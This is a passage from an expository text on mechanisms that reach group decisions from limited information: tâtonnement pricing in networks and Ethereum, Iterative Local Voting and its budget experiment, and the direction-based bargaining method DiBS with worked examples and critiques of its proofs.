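Engineers use the same update to share the capacity of communication networks. In *Rate Control for Communication Networks* (1998), Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan modelled users who send data along fixed routes over a network's links. Each user decides how much to pay per unit of time, and its sending rate is that payment divided by the price of its route, which is the sum of the prices of the links along it. In the version closest to tâtonnement, each link raises its price when total traffic exceeds its capacity and lowers it when traffic is below capacity. Setting a link's price requires measuring only the total traffic through it, without identifying the senders or destinations.

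Suppose two links in a row each have a capacity of 1. One user sends data over both, and each link also carries one local user. Each of the three users spends 1 per unit of time. When each link's price is 1, the local users send at rate 1 and the long-distance user, who faces a total price of 2, sends at rate 1/2, so each link has traffic of 1.5. If each link repeatedly multiplies its price by 1 plus half its traffic in excess of capacity, the prices rise to 1.25, then 1.375, and approach 1.5. At that price, the local users send at rate 2/3 and the long-distance user at rate 1/3.

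This is a Fisher market. The links are the goods, the payments are the budgets, and the long-distance user is a Leontief buyer, since capacity on one link is useless to it without the same capacity on the other. The final rates maximise the sum of the users' log rates, weighted by their payments. Kelly called this proportional fairness, meaning that a change to any other feasible rates would bring percentage losses that, weighted by payment, at least equal the weighted percentage gains. Total traffic is 5/3, compared with 2 if the long-distance user were shut out and 1.5 if all three users had a rate of 1/2.

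Blockchains provide a more recent use, and in their 2023 paper Goktas and colleagues mention the pricing of transactions among the practical applications of tâtonnement. Since August 2021, the Ethereum network has charged a base fee for each unit of computation in a transaction, and adjusts it after every block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. The network sets a target for the computation in a block and multiplies the fee by

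1 + (1/8) × (amount used − target)/target

This is the multiplicative rule from the two-buyer example, with a step size of 1/8 and the target in place of supply. Six full blocks in a row roughly double the fee. The transactions are public, but the rule uses only their total and requires no information about what any user would have been willing to pay.

Ethereum differs from a Fisher market in two ways that matter for convergence. Its users don't have fixed budgets that they must spend and can wait for a lower fee, so the guarantees for Fisher markets do not carry over directly. Each block also reveals only part of the demand, because it can hold at most twice the target. The fee therefore rises by 12.5% after a full block whether ten or ten thousand transactions are left waiting.

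## How can a group settle a shared policy through small edits by sampled people?

Posted prices can accommodate different tastes because each buyer can buy a different bundle. Residents of a city share a single public budget, so a mediator needs another way to combine their preferences. Garg and colleagues designed Iterative Local Voting for such decisions. In this procedure, randomly drawn voters make ever smaller edits to a draft. The researchers worked out which preferences lead this process to a good outcome, then tried it on the US federal budget with more than 2,000 people.

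### What counts as a small edit?

If the draft is a single number, the permitted distance has an obvious meaning. If it contains several numbers, the mediator has to decide how to measure the size of an edit. Garg and colleagues compare three limits. With an allowance of $10 billion, they work as follows:

- The L1 limit applies to the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. A voter could add $6 billion to one item and cut $4 billion from another.
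- The L2 limit applies to the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A voter could add $6 billion to one item and cut $8 billion from another.
- The L∞ limit applies to each item separately. A voter could add or cut up to $10 billion on every item.

Mathematicians call the set of drafts within such a limit a ball, although only the L2 version is round.

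The type of limit affects how voters change the budget. For example, a voter might want $60 billion more for defence and $20 billion less for health. Under the L∞ limit, they add $10 billion to defence and cut $10 billion from health, since neither change uses up allowance for the other. Under the L2 limit, a voter who cares about the straight-line distance to their ideal budget moves directly towards it, adding about $9.5 billion to defence and cutting about $3.2 billion from health. Under the L1 limit, a voter who cares only about the largest gap between the current budget and their ideal adds the full $10 billion to defence and leaves health unchanged.

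### A welfare function that nobody wrote down

The procedure imitates stochastic gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that takes each downhill step using a random sample instead of the whole function. Let cᵢ(x) be voter i's cost when the group adopts draft x. The average cost in a group of n voters is

F(x) = (1/n) [c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)]

The slope of F is the average of the slopes of the voters' costs, so the slope of a randomly drawn voter's cost equals the slope of F on average, though any one draw may be far off. A mediator who takes many small steps, each downhill for one randomly drawn voter, will therefore drift downhill on F. Voters who edit the draft to suit themselves take these steps for the mediator, who never needs to know F or any voter's cost.

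If the steps shrink too fast, the draft can stall before it reaches the minimum, and if they don't shrink enough, each new voter keeps moving it away. Dividing the initial step length by the round number avoids both problems. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the draft can travel any distance. The sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays below 1.65, which is enough to make the random errors die out.

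Real gradient descent would also take a longer step for a voter whose cost falls steeply. Here the mediator fixes the step length, so an edit shows which way a voter wants to go but not how much is at stake for them. This loses nothing if each voter's cost is the straight-line distance to their ideal point. One unit of movement towards that point then always reduces the cost by one, so every voter's gradient has the same length and equal steps are correct.

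The other two limits suit other kinds of cost. If a voter's cost is the sum of the gaps on all items, closing any gap by a dollar lowers the cost equally, so the correct step changes every item by the same amount, as voters do under the L∞ limit. If the cost is the largest gap, the correct step changes only the item with that gap, as voters do under the L1 limit.

The match is imperfect because a voter whose ideal point is within reach stops there, taking a shorter step than the mathematics requires. Garg and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing such a voter falls at least as fast as the permitted distance. The resulting errors have a finite sum and don't prevent convergence.

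### Three agents settle at the median

The running example has three agents with ideal points of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose the proposal starts at 0.5 and each sampled agent moves it 0.02 towards their ideal point, or all the way if the ideal point is closer. Two agents move it down and one moves it up, so it falls by 0.02/3 per draw on average and takes about 30 draws to reach 0.3. Below 0.3, the agents at 0.3 and 0.9 both move it up and only the agent at 0.2 moves it down. At 0.3, the middle agent leaves it there, and the agent who would move it down is as likely to be sampled as the one who would move it up. The proposal therefore settles around 0.3, the median of the ideal points.

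The third agent is six times as far from 0.3 as the first, but this doesn't affect the result because both take steps of the same length. If the third agent's ideal point were 0.4 or 1 instead of 0.9, the result would still be 0.3. Only moving it below 0.3 would change the median, so the agent can't gain here by exaggerating.

The welfare function behind this outcome is the sum of plain distances, |x − 0.2| + |x − 0.3| + |x − 0.9|, which equals 0.7 at the median and is higher everywhere else. But the agents' actual losses are squared distances, whose sum is 0.37 at the median and only 0.29 at the mean (0.467). The process minimises total distance whichever of these losses the agents have, because the step size is the same for both.

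The proposal keeps fluctuating around 0.3 if the step size is fixed. Shrinking the steps lets it settle, but it may take much longer to reach 0.3. If the permitted distance in round t is 0.1/t, the expected movement from 0.5 adds up to 0.2 only after 227 draws. The first agent drawn can move the proposal by 0.1, but the hundredth can move it by only 0.001.

### Which preferences come with a guarantee?

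The convergence theorems require three conditions. The possible drafts must form a bounded set that includes its edges and any mixture of two drafts in it. Each voter must have exactly one ideal point. The mediator must draw voters independently from a population whose ideal points are spread out enough that no single point is the ideal of a sizeable share of voters. Three agents don't meet the last condition, but with only one number to choose, we could check the outcome directly.

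Under these conditions, Garg and colleagues prove that the draft converges with probability 1 in the following cases, if the process runs indefinitely.

| A voter's cost | Limit on edits | Where the draft settles |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the ideal point | L2 | Welfare optimum |
| Sum of the gaps on all items | L∞ | Welfare optimum, which is also the median on each item |
| Largest gap on any item | L1 | Welfare optimum |
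| Weighted sum of straight-line distances, one for each part of the decision | L2 | Welfare optimum, if all voters' weights are on a common scale |
| Sum of separate costs, one for each item | L∞ | Median of the ideal points on each item |

The fourth case could describe a town that has to place a library and a clinic. Each resident has a preferred spot for each building, and some care more about the clinic than the library. The procedure treats each resident's weights as if their squares added up to 1, so nobody gains influence by caring more about everything. In all four cases, "welfare optimum" means the best outcome after putting everyone's costs on the same scale.

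All five results hold both for voters who choose the best draft within reach and for voters who move as far as the limit permits in the direction that lowers their cost fastest. For the second kind, the first three results also hold when the cost is the p-th root of the sum of the gaps, each raised to the power p, and the limit uses the same formula with a power q such that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Whether this extension also holds for the first kind is an open question.

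The last row covers the widest range of preferences, because each item can have its own cost curve, as long as each further step from the ideal adds at least as much cost as the one before. But setting every item to its median can give a poor outcome. Suppose three projects can each receive any level of funding from 0 to 1. Each third of the voters wants full funding for a different project and none for the other two, and each voter's cost is the sum of the squared gaps. For each project, two thirds of the voters want no funding, so the median is 0 and every voter has a cost of 1. Funding all three at 1/3 would reduce everybody's cost to 2/3. Garg and colleagues' abstract can be read as claiming Pareto optimality for such preferences, but their theorem proves only that the draft reaches the medians, which are not Pareto optimal in this example.

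Outside these cases, there is generally no proof that the draft settles. A natural example is a voter whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the budget deficit. How much this voter minds another billion for defence depends on what the group spends on health and raises in tax, so the voter can't judge each item separately.

In the L2 limit, if voters follow their steepest direction and their average direction varies smoothly from one draft to another, the draft can come to rest only at a directional equilibrium, where everyone's preferred directions cancel when each counts equally. The result doesn't establish that the draft ever reaches such a point. *Directional equilibria* (Chung and Duggan, 2018) studies these points for voters with general spatial preferences and describes them as stable against the forces that all the voters apply.

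Averaging everyone's preferred direction is an older idea than letting sampled voters edit one after another. *Aggregating Local Preferences to Guide Marginal Policy Adjustments* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) proposes surveying people about which small changes they want and combining the answers into a single adjustment to current policy. Garg and colleagues show that, at least in the cases they prove, the mediator can skip the survey and let one voter at a time adjust the policy.

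### Two thousand workers edit the federal budget

To find out how real people behave, Garg and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers edited four parts of the federal budget: defence; healthcare; transportation, science and education; and income tax. They moved sliders while the page showed how much of their allowance they had used and the resulting deficit. The researchers let the deficit vary instead of forcing the budget to balance, since workers might answer differently if they knew somebody would adjust their numbers afterwards.

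Three separate groups of about 200 workers were assigned to each of the three limits. Every worker edited two drafts with different starting points, and each pair of groups had one starting point in common. This design can show whether the result depends on where a draft starts or who edits it. Workers in a tenth group had no limit. They stated their ideal budget and gave each item a weight from 0 to 10 for how much they cared about it.

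The researchers had already changed the procedure after pilot runs in which the first few voters moved the draft so far that there weren't enough later voters to bring it back. In the main experiment, they averaged ten edits before updating the draft and reduced the allowance only about every 60 submissions. By a rough calculation for 200 workers, the first worker accounts for 17% of the total movement permitted under the original rule, but less than 1% under the revised rule. The theorems still apply because an average of ten edits, like a single edit, points in the right direction on average. With averaging, the mediator needs only the sum of each batch, although the researchers recorded every edit.

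The L∞ limit worked best. All six drafts quickly converged to the same budget and stayed together, despite different starting points and workers. Except on healthcare, the result was almost exactly the median of the ideal budgets that the tenth group stated.

Under the L2 limit, each group's two drafts converged, but the three groups ended up at two different budgets. Under the L1 limit, even two drafts edited by the same workers sometimes ended up different, and some drafts that had agreed on an item later diverged.

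Garg and colleagues conclude that the L2 drafts had reached different equilibria. They checked the last 30 edits at each point, scaled by the allowance, and found that these had mostly begun to cancel out, so the drafts hadn't stopped merely because the allowance was shrinking. But edits would cancel out whether one population had two equilibria or the groups happened to want different things, and this check can't tell which was the case. The starting point doesn't explain the split, because groups that shared one still ended at different budgets. Chance differences between groups might explain it, though the L∞ groups were no larger and agreed with one another. Either way, an L2 vote on a real budget could have gone differently with a different 200 people, which would have given the losing side good reason to ask for a rerun.

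The workers seemed to understand the limits, because they concentrated their changes on one item most under L1, spread them more evenly under L2 and most evenly under L∞. Of the three versions, L∞ was the quickest to read and complete, and L2 took the longest. Stating one ideal budget with weights took longer on average than editing two drafts under any of the limits, even though its instructions were quicker to read.

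### Indifferent voters and sticky sliders

Many workers left much of their allowance unused. Under the L∞ limit, changing one item doesn't reduce the allowance for the others, so a voter who is far from their ideal on an item should move it as far as possible. Even among workers who wrote longer explanations than most, only about 40% did so. Workers used 74% of the allowance on the two items they rated most important and 61% on the two they rated least important.

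Garg and colleagues infer that people are roughly indifferent over wide ranges, especially on items they care less about. Such indifference conflicts with the preferences assumed in their proof that the L2 version converges, and may partly explain why that version didn't settle on one budget. They interpret the success of the L∞ version as a sign that people judge budget items more or less separately and mind each extra dollar of deficit equally, but they didn't test this formally.

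Workers may have left some of their allowance unused because they tended to leave sliders at the default position. Among workers who stated an ideal budget, the most common answer on every item was the default, which was the estimated 2016 figure. They also rarely lowered a weight from its default of 5, and raised other weights instead. Workers who edited drafts probably stuck to the default too, though Garg and colleagues argue that this only slows the process, because the default is the current draft. But the page also showed how far each item was from its 2016 level. If that drew both groups towards the actual budget, it would help explain why their results matched so closely.

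The experiment could show only whether the procedure gives the same answer twice, but not whether that answer is good for the workers who gave it. The outcome did not affect anyone's taxes, and the researchers had no independent measure of what the workers would gain or lose from it.

Behrens and Swierczek (2025), in *Multi-dimensional voting beyond peak-preferences*, object that a ballot with a single ideal point can't express indifference, ignorance about an item or the view that some items matter more than others. They propose that each voter submit a series of nested regions with decreasing weights. The first region contains all the outcomes that tie as the voter's favourite. A voter who knows a lot about schools but nothing about defence could make that region narrow in the schools dimension and wide in the defence dimension. This ballot is harder to fill in than a small edit, so it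 loses some of the simplicity that made the L∞ version quick.

### Ethereum's gas limit

No government appears to have used Iterative Local Voting for a real budget, but the Ethereum network sets one of its main parameters, the gas limit, in a similar way. The gas limit caps the amount of computation in a block. The network picks a validator, one of the participants who maintain the blockchain, to propose each block. Each proposer can move the limit by up to 1/1024 of its current value (Busa, 2026, *EIP-8261*).

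Each proposer moves the limit towards its own preferred value, so the limit drifts towards the median of the validators' preferred values, weighted by how often each validator proposes a block. *Ethereum Increases Gas Limit, Enabling More Transactions Per Block* (Jakobson) reports one such increase, from 30 million to 36 million units. If every proposer had pushed upwards, this would have taken at least 187 blocks, or 37 minutes at one block every 12 seconds. With 60% pushing up and 40% pushing down, it would have taken about three hours. Unlike the steps in Iterative Local Voting, these steps don't shrink over time, so the limit never quite settles, but it can follow the validators if they change their minds.

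In practice, many votes are software defaults, used by operators who haven't chosen a preferred limit. The default changes whenever they install a new version. If developers release a higher default early, operators who update promptly start voting the limit up before the network has agreed that the new level is safe. Busa proposes that defaults change at a scheduled time instead. Operators could still choose any value, but the software would warn them about any value above the recommended maximum.

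## How can a mediator find a fair compromise from directions alone?

In Iterative Local Voting, a voter who is nearly satisfied can move the proposal as far as one who wants something very different. Gupta and colleagues' Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) instead gives more weight to agents whose ideal points are further from the proposal, and all agents answer in every round.

### What a direction leaves out

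DiBS relies on a direction oracle, a source that answers in which direction an agent would most like the current proposal to move, but not how strongly. The answer comes from the gradient of the agent's cost, which lists how steeply the cost rises with each number in the proposal. The cost falls fastest in the opposite direction. If agent i has cost ℓᵢ, its preferred direction at proposal x is

dᵢ(x) = −∇ℓᵢ(x) / ‖∇ℓᵢ(x)‖

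where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient and the double bars stand for straight-line length. Dividing by the length gives every answer a length of 1, except at the agent's ideal point, where the answer is zero. Suppose an agent's cost rises by 3 for each extra unit of one budget item and falls by 4 for each extra unit of another. Its preferred direction is (−0.6, 0.8). An agent with slopes of 300 and −400 gives the same answer.

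People usually can't state a gradient, but a mediator can estimate its direction by asking them to compare the current proposal with nearby ones. Gupta and colleagues did this in an experiment on investment portfolios.

Dividing a gradient by its length removes the effect of any smoothly increasing transformation of the cost, not just the unit of utility. If we replace a cost ℓ with g(ℓ), where g is such a transformation, the chain rule gives the new gradient as g′(ℓ)∇ℓ. Since g′(ℓ) is a positive number, it cancels when we divide by the length, and the direction stays the same.

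Gupta and colleagues use this fact to prove that no procedure based only on directions can find the Nash bargaining solution in every problem with convex costs. In their example, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first has cost x² and wants 0, while the second has cost (x − 1)² and wants 1. Each has a cost of 1 if they don't agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, (1 − x²)(1 − (x − 1)²), which is highest at x = 1/2. If the first agent's cost is x⁴ instead, it still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the mediator receives the same directions. But the product of the gains is now highest at about x = 0.596. A procedure that returns the same outcome for the same directions must be wrong in at least one case.

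The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative to Nash's, has the same problem. It gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain that agent could get. Here each agent could gain at most 1, so the solution equalises their costs. The compromise is 1/2 when the first agent's cost is x², but about 0.618 when it is x⁴.

Gupta and colleagues treat the change from x² to x⁴ as a distortion of the same preferences. By Nash's account, these are different preferences, because the agents would accept different gambles. Suppose the first agent can either have x = 1/2 for certain or gamble between 0 and 1. With cost x², it gambles if the chance of ending up at 1 is below 25%, and with cost x⁴, only if that chance is below 6.25%. The Nash solution gives the more cautious agent less of what it wants. But the mediator can't tell which agent is more cautious from any number of directions,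 because directions don't depend on attitudes to risk.

This may seem to conflict with the Fisher markets, where a mediator who sees only total demand can reach the Nash solution. But those markets fix the scale of utility in advance, so that doubling a bundle doubles a buyer's utility. A direction then contains enough information to climb the Nash product. For such a utility u, a bundle b satisfies u(b) = b·∇u(b), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The gradient of log u is therefore

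∇u / u = d / (b·d)

where d is the buyer's preferred direction. The right-hand side contains only the direction and the bundle. In the earlier two-good market, Ana's direction at half a unit of each good is (4, 1)/√17, and the formula gives slopes of 1.6 and 0.4, as it should for 0.8 log x + 0.2 log y. A mediator in a general bargaining problem has neither this scale nor the fixed budgets that weight the buyers.

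### Weighting each direction by distance

The simplest way to use directions is to add them up and move the proposal a little way along the sum, but this fails with two opposed agents. If the proposal starts at 0.9, the agent who wants 0 answers −1 and the agent who wants 1 answers +1. The sum is zero, so the proposal stays at 0.9, where the first agent's loss is 0.81 and the second's is 0.01. A proposal that starts at 0.1 also stays there, so whoever chooses the starting point determines the outcome.

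DiBS multiplies each direction by the distance to the agent's ideal point. Let rᵢ(x) be the straight-line distance from the proposal to agent i's ideal point. The next proposal is

x + α [r₁(x)d₁(x) + r₂(x)d₂(x) + … + rₙ(x)dₙ(x)]

where the step size α shrinks over the rounds.

The mediator therefore needs each agent's ideal point as well as its directions. It can ask the agent for this point directly, or find it beforehand by following that agent's answers alone until the agent no longer wants to move. Each agent has to reveal its favourite outcome but doesn't have to state a utility.

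With the two opposed agents, the weighted answers at 0.9 are −0.9 and +0.1, which add up to −0.8. If we keep α at 1/4 for simplicity, the proposal moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, halving its distance from 1/2 each time. It moves the same way if the first agent's cost is x⁴.

In the running example, the ideal points are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. At x = 0.5, the weighted answers are −0.3, −0.2 and +0.4, so the sum is −0.1 and the proposal should fall. More generally, each weighted answer equals the agent's ideal point minus x, so the sum is

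(0.2 − x) + (0.3 − x) + (0.9 − x) = 1.4 − 3x

This is zero at x = 0.467, the mean of the ideal points. With α = 0.1, the proposal moves from 0.5 to 0.49, then 0.483, then 0.478, closing 30% of the remaining gap to the mean each round. Adding up the unweighted directions would take the proposal to 0.3, the median.

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so in this case DiBS also minimises the agents' total loss. This depends on their losses being equally steep. If the third agent's loss were ten times its squared distance, the total loss would be lowest at 0.792, but DiBS would still settle at 0.467.

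When the group is choosing a single number, the shape of the agents' cost functions doesn't affect the result, as long as each agent always wants to move towards its ideal point. The same is true of proposals with several numbers if each agent cares only about the straight-line distance to its ideal point. In these cases the mediator could skip the rounds and average the ideal points.

Directions add information when agents care about some items more than others. Suppose two towns decide how much to spend on a shared road, x, and a shared park, y, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Town A wants to spend nothing and objects more to the park, so its dissatisfaction is x² + 9y². Town B wants to spend the maximum on both and cares more about the road, so its dissatisfaction is 9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The average of their ideal points is (0.5, 0.5), where each town's dissatisfaction is 2.5. At that point,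 A's preferred direction is about (−0.11, −0.99) and B's is about (0.99, 0.11). The ideal points are equally far away, so DiBS gives the two directions equal weight, and their sum points towards more road and less park. The proposal settles at (0.9, 0.1), where each town's dissatisfaction is 0.9.

### What do the theorems guarantee?

Gupta and colleagues' main guarantee uses a condition called Pareto stationarity. A proposal is Pareto stationary if there are nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted average of the agents' gradients zero. No such weights exist if moving in some direction would reduce every agent's cost at a nonzero rate. Every Pareto optimal proposal away from the edge of the permitted range is Pareto stationary. If all the costs are strictly convex (they curve upwards everywhere), every Pareto stationary proposal is also Pareto optimal.

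Pareto stationarity is easy to meet and doesn't make an outcome fair. In the running example, every number from 0.2 to 0.9 is Pareto stationary. An agent's ideal point always qualifies, because that agent's gradient is zero there and that agent can be given all the weight.

When DiBS comes to rest, the weighted directions add up to zero. Each direction is a gradient divided by its length, with the sign reversed, so weights proportional to rᵢ/‖∇ℓᵢ‖ make the gradients cancel. Every resting point is therefore Pareto stationary. Gupta and colleagues state these further properties:

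| Property | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| At least one resting point exists | Convex costs, with all Pareto optimal proposals away from the edge of the permitted range |
| The proposal approaches the set of resting points from any start | As above, with strongly convex and smooth costs and suitably shrinking steps |
| The result stays the same if an agent's cost is rescaled | The rescaling is smooth and strictly increasing |
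| The order in which the mediator lists the agents does not matter | None |
| Removing options that the group would not have chosen does not change the result | There is exactly one resting point |

A cost is strongly convex if it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate, which rules out flat stretches where the agent is indifferent. It is smooth if its slope never changes faster than some fixed rate. The steps can shrink as they do in Iterative Local Voting. Gupta and colleagues give no bound on how many rounds convergence takes and list finding one as an open problem.

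The convergence proof has a gap. It requires an agent's weighted direction to change, on balance, against any movement of the proposal. Gupta and colleagues check this for movements along the agent's preferred direction and at right angles to it, but not for combinations of the two, where it can fail. Suppose an agent's ideal point is (0, 0) and its cost is x² + 25y². Its weighted direction is about (−17.7, −17.7) at (25, 1) and (−14.8, −21.4) at (26, 1.5). Moving the proposal by (1, 0.5) therefore changes the weighted direction by about (2.9, −3.7). The dot product of these two changes is about 1, but the proof requires it to be negative. The theorem may still be true, and we can confirm convergence directly when agents care only about straight-line distance. The published argument doesn't establish convergence for agents with more lopsided preferences.

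The symmetry property is weaker than Nash's. Nash required that bargainers in a symmetrical situation gain equally, while Gupta and colleagues require only that the order of the agents make no difference. Adding up unweighted directions also satisfies this weaker property, even though it can leave two symmetrically placed agents at 0.9. This unfair procedure is also unaffected by rescaling and stops only at Pareto stationary points. DiBS differs from it in using distance weights, which none of these three properties requires.

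The last property in the table is guaranteed only when removing options leaves every agent's ideal point in place. Suppose the two opposed agents can no longer choose any number above 0.6. Their earlier compromise of 1/2 is still available, so the Nash solution stays there. But the second agent's favourite available outcome is now 0.6, and DiBS settles halfway between 0 and 0.6, at 0.3. Gupta and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case because they require all Pareto optimal proposals to lie away from the edge.

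### Ten agents and two groups

Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS on a problem that their convergence theorem doesn't cover. Ten simulated agents start in a circle on a square with sides of 10, and the proposal is a list of all their positions, 20 numbers in total. The odd-numbered agents form one group and the even-numbered agents form the other. Each agent wants to be near the centre, ideally about 0.55 from agents in its own group and 2.75 from those in the other. The agents' costs are not convex, so a procedure that follows slopes could get stuck in a poor arrangement.

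The researchers compared DiBS with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which they computed from the agents' full costs. All three produced reasonable formations. DiBS kept agents slightly closer to the centre, while the other two put slightly more emphasis on keeping the groups together.

They then squared the odd-numbered agents' costs but kept the minus signs, so each agent still ranked the formations in the same order. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formations shifted sharply in favour of the odd-numbered agents, but the DiBS formation stayed balanced. The costs are always negative and the researchers set the cost of disagreement to zero, so an agent's gain is the size of its cost. Squaring that gain makes the agent count twice in the Nash product, which is why the Nash formation shifted.

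DiBS had to pass this test because it uses only directions and ideal points, which the squaring doesn't change. Its convergence with these costs is more informative. But the researchers report only one starting formation and judge the balance of the outcome from plots, so we can't tell how often DiBS would do well on similar problems.

*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to non-convex costs. Its theorem is that, if the proposals stay within a bounded region, DiBS keeps returning ever closer to some Pareto stationary point. This is weaker than convergence, and the proof has a gap here too. The proof assumes that whenever the proposal leaves the neighbourhood of a limit point, it comes back within some fixed number of rounds. But a process that circles, like the prices in Scarf's economy, needs more and more rounds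 for each lap as its steps shrink. The proof therefore doesn't rule out circling, although neither paper reports a case of DiBS circling.

The same paper applies DiBS to training one neural network on several tasks. Each task is an agent, the proposal is the network's internal settings, and the network's error on a task measures how bad the proposal is for that agent. Finding the ideal settings for every task would take a lot of computation, so the mediator uses the current slope of each task's error to estimate the best point within a small radius of the current settings. These substitute ideal points are all equally far from the current settings, so their distance weights are equal. The version that takes one step per update adds the directions without weighting them.

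The one-step version brings back the stalling problem. In one of the paper's examples, two tasks have ideal points at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Full DiBS moves from (0, 0.9) to the balanced point (0, 0), but the one-step version would stay at (0, 0.9) because the two directions cancel. Taking more steps within the same small radius wouldn't help, since the first step is already zero.

The training results still show the benefit of insensitivity to scale. On a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, the one-step version succeeded at 89% of the tasks, compared with 97% for a method based on the Nash solution. Murthy and colleagues then distorted the rewards for one task at a time. Under three distortions, the one-step version succeeded at 85%, 92% and 70% of the tasks, while the best competing method succeeded at 70%, 83% and 57%. Training with the Nash-based method failed in all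 three cases. The drop to 70% is consistent with the theory, because distorting a reward can change the error that the network minimises in ways that don't preserve its order.

Neither paper tests DiBS with more than 11 agents. The computation in each round grows only in proportion to the number of agents and the length of the proposal, so a computer could handle larger groups. It is still unclear whether large groups of people would keep supplying directions every round.

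### Improving the deal for everyone at each step

Earlier researchers also built mediators that work without utilities, but most looked for changes that would benefit everyone. In *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model*, Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen (1999) designed a procedure for two parties negotiating over continuous quantities. A mediator asks simple questions and uses the answers to pick compromises that both parties prefer to the current one. Under fairly general assumptions, the procedure ends at a Pareto optimal agreement, and the parties reveal little about their utilities. According to Aalto University's *Method of Improving Directions*, the process starts from a given initial agreement, and a party's typical task is to choose which of two alternatives it prefers.

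*Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) generalises the approach to more than two parties. Gupta and colleagues still class it as a two-agent method because, in their reading, it does not guarantee mutual improvement or convergence with more than two agents.

*Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) studies two agents who trade directly, without a mediator. One agent makes offers, and the other only accepts or rejects them. The offering agent starts with a cone of directions that might match the other's gradient. It picks a trade that benefits itself and cuts across the middle of the cone, so that a rejection rules out about half the remaining directions. With n goods, it fits a narrower cone around the remaining directions after n − 1 rejections, which means two rejections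 if the goods are coffee, milk and sugar. A rejection can be misleading because real trades aren't infinitely small, so the algorithm widens each new cone to allow for this. After an accepted trade, the agent first offers the same trade again, because the other agent's preferences have probably not changed much.

Every accepted trade leaves both agents at least as well off. If their utilities are suitably well-behaved, enough rejections in a row show that no trade would benefit both agents by more than a small amount. In a study with human participants, when both sides wanted much the same resources, the algorithm reached more accepted trades with fewer offers than the comparison methods.

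Gupta and colleagues object that this approach depends too heavily on the starting point. No change benefits both the agent who wants 0 and the agent who wants 1, so both methods stop wherever they start, even at 0.9. DiBS moves away from 0.9, but its first step, to 0.7, raises the cost for the agent who wants 1 from 0.01 to 0.09.

Which behaviour is better depends on what the starting point represents. If a mediator picked 0.9 arbitrarily, there is no reason to protect the agent it happened to favour. If 0.9 is an existing contract, the second agent has a good reason to insist on mutual gains. DiBS also ignores what agents would get without an agreement. If the second agent could secure a cost of 0.1 by walking away, it would refuse DiBS's proposal of 1/2, which would give it a cost of 0.25. The Nash solution never leaves an agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. DiBS is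 therefore better suited to groups that are already bound to accept the result than to groups whose members can leave.

### Could the mediator work from the total?

DiBS as published requires the mediator to see each agent's direction and ideal point, but the update uses only the sum of the weighted directions. Each agent could therefore compute its own term, rᵢ(x)dᵢ(x), and send it through secure aggregation, though Gupta and colleagues don't propose this. In the running example, the agents would submit −0.3, −0.2 and +0.4 at x = 0.5, and the mediator would see only their sum, −0.1. It would still reach 0.467 without learning anyone's ideal point.

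The drawback is that nobody could check the distances. If the agent at 0.9 adds 0.52 to its term in every round, the proposal settles at 0.64 instead of 0.467. A mediator who could see individual terms would notice that the agent submits 0.92 at x = 0.5, although no permitted outcome is more than 0.5 away. But the totals look normal, because three honest agents with ideal points at 0.32, 0.7 and 0.9 would produce the same totals.

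Hiding the terms thus removes a partial safeguard. A mediator who sees every answer can't verify that an agent's stated ideal point is its real one, but the mediator can require that point to be a possible one and calculate the distance itself.

### Is distance a fair measure of stake?

DiBS compares distances instead of utilities. Gupta and colleagues justify this by pointing out that all agents share the same decision space, while each agent's utility may have its own scale. But someone still has to choose the units of that space, and this choice can change the result.

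In the two-town example, suppose the mediator measures road spending in units a tenth as large, so that its scale runs from 0 to 10, and leaves the park's scale alone. Neither town's preferences have changed, but differences in road spending now dominate the distances. DiBS settles where the two ideal points are equally far away in the new units, at about 50% of the maximum for the road and 1% for the park. Town A's cost falls from 0.9 to 0.26, while town B's rises from 0.9 to 3.18. A mediator could therefore favor town A by changing the units, without misreporting any answers.

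When every item is an amount of money, it seems natural to use the same unit for all of them. But some decisions combine items with no common unit, such as a tax rate and the location of a clinic. Even a single number can have more than one natural scale. If two drivers want speed limits of 50 and 100 km/h, averaging the speeds gives 75 km/h. Averaging the travel times of 1.2 and 0.6 minutes per kilometre gives 0.9 minutes per kilometre, or about 67 km/h.

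Some models, such as the one in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), assume that agents always prefer outcomes closer to their ideal points. In that paper, a mediator suggests compromises around which coalitions can form. Under this assumption, distance correctly ranks the outcomes for each agent, but we can't tell from it whether a given distance matters equally to two agents. For example, a speed limit 10 km/h below their ideal may hardly affect one driver but make another lose an hour's pay every day.

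A mediator could also measure an agent's stake by the share of all outcomes that the agent prefers to the proposal. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) bases a two-agent procedure on a similar comparison. The first agent offers a set of outcomes. The second agent either picks one of them or proposes another set at least as large, from which the first agent must choose.

Suppose again that the first agent wants 0 and the second wants 1. If the first agent offers everything from 0 to 0.4, the second does best to reject the offer and counter with everything from 0.6 to 1, which forces the first to accept 0.6. The first agent therefore does better to offer everything from 0 to 0.5, and the second can do no better than to pick 0.5. They reach the same compromise as under DiBS without reporting a distance, a direction or an ideal point.

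Changing the units of road spending wouldn't affect this measure, because it would multiply the size of every set by the same factor. The speed limit is still a problem, because half the range of speeds is not half the range of travel times. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't resolved the ethical difficulties of comparing one person's gains with another's.

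## What does a system learn when many people's comparisons are pooled?

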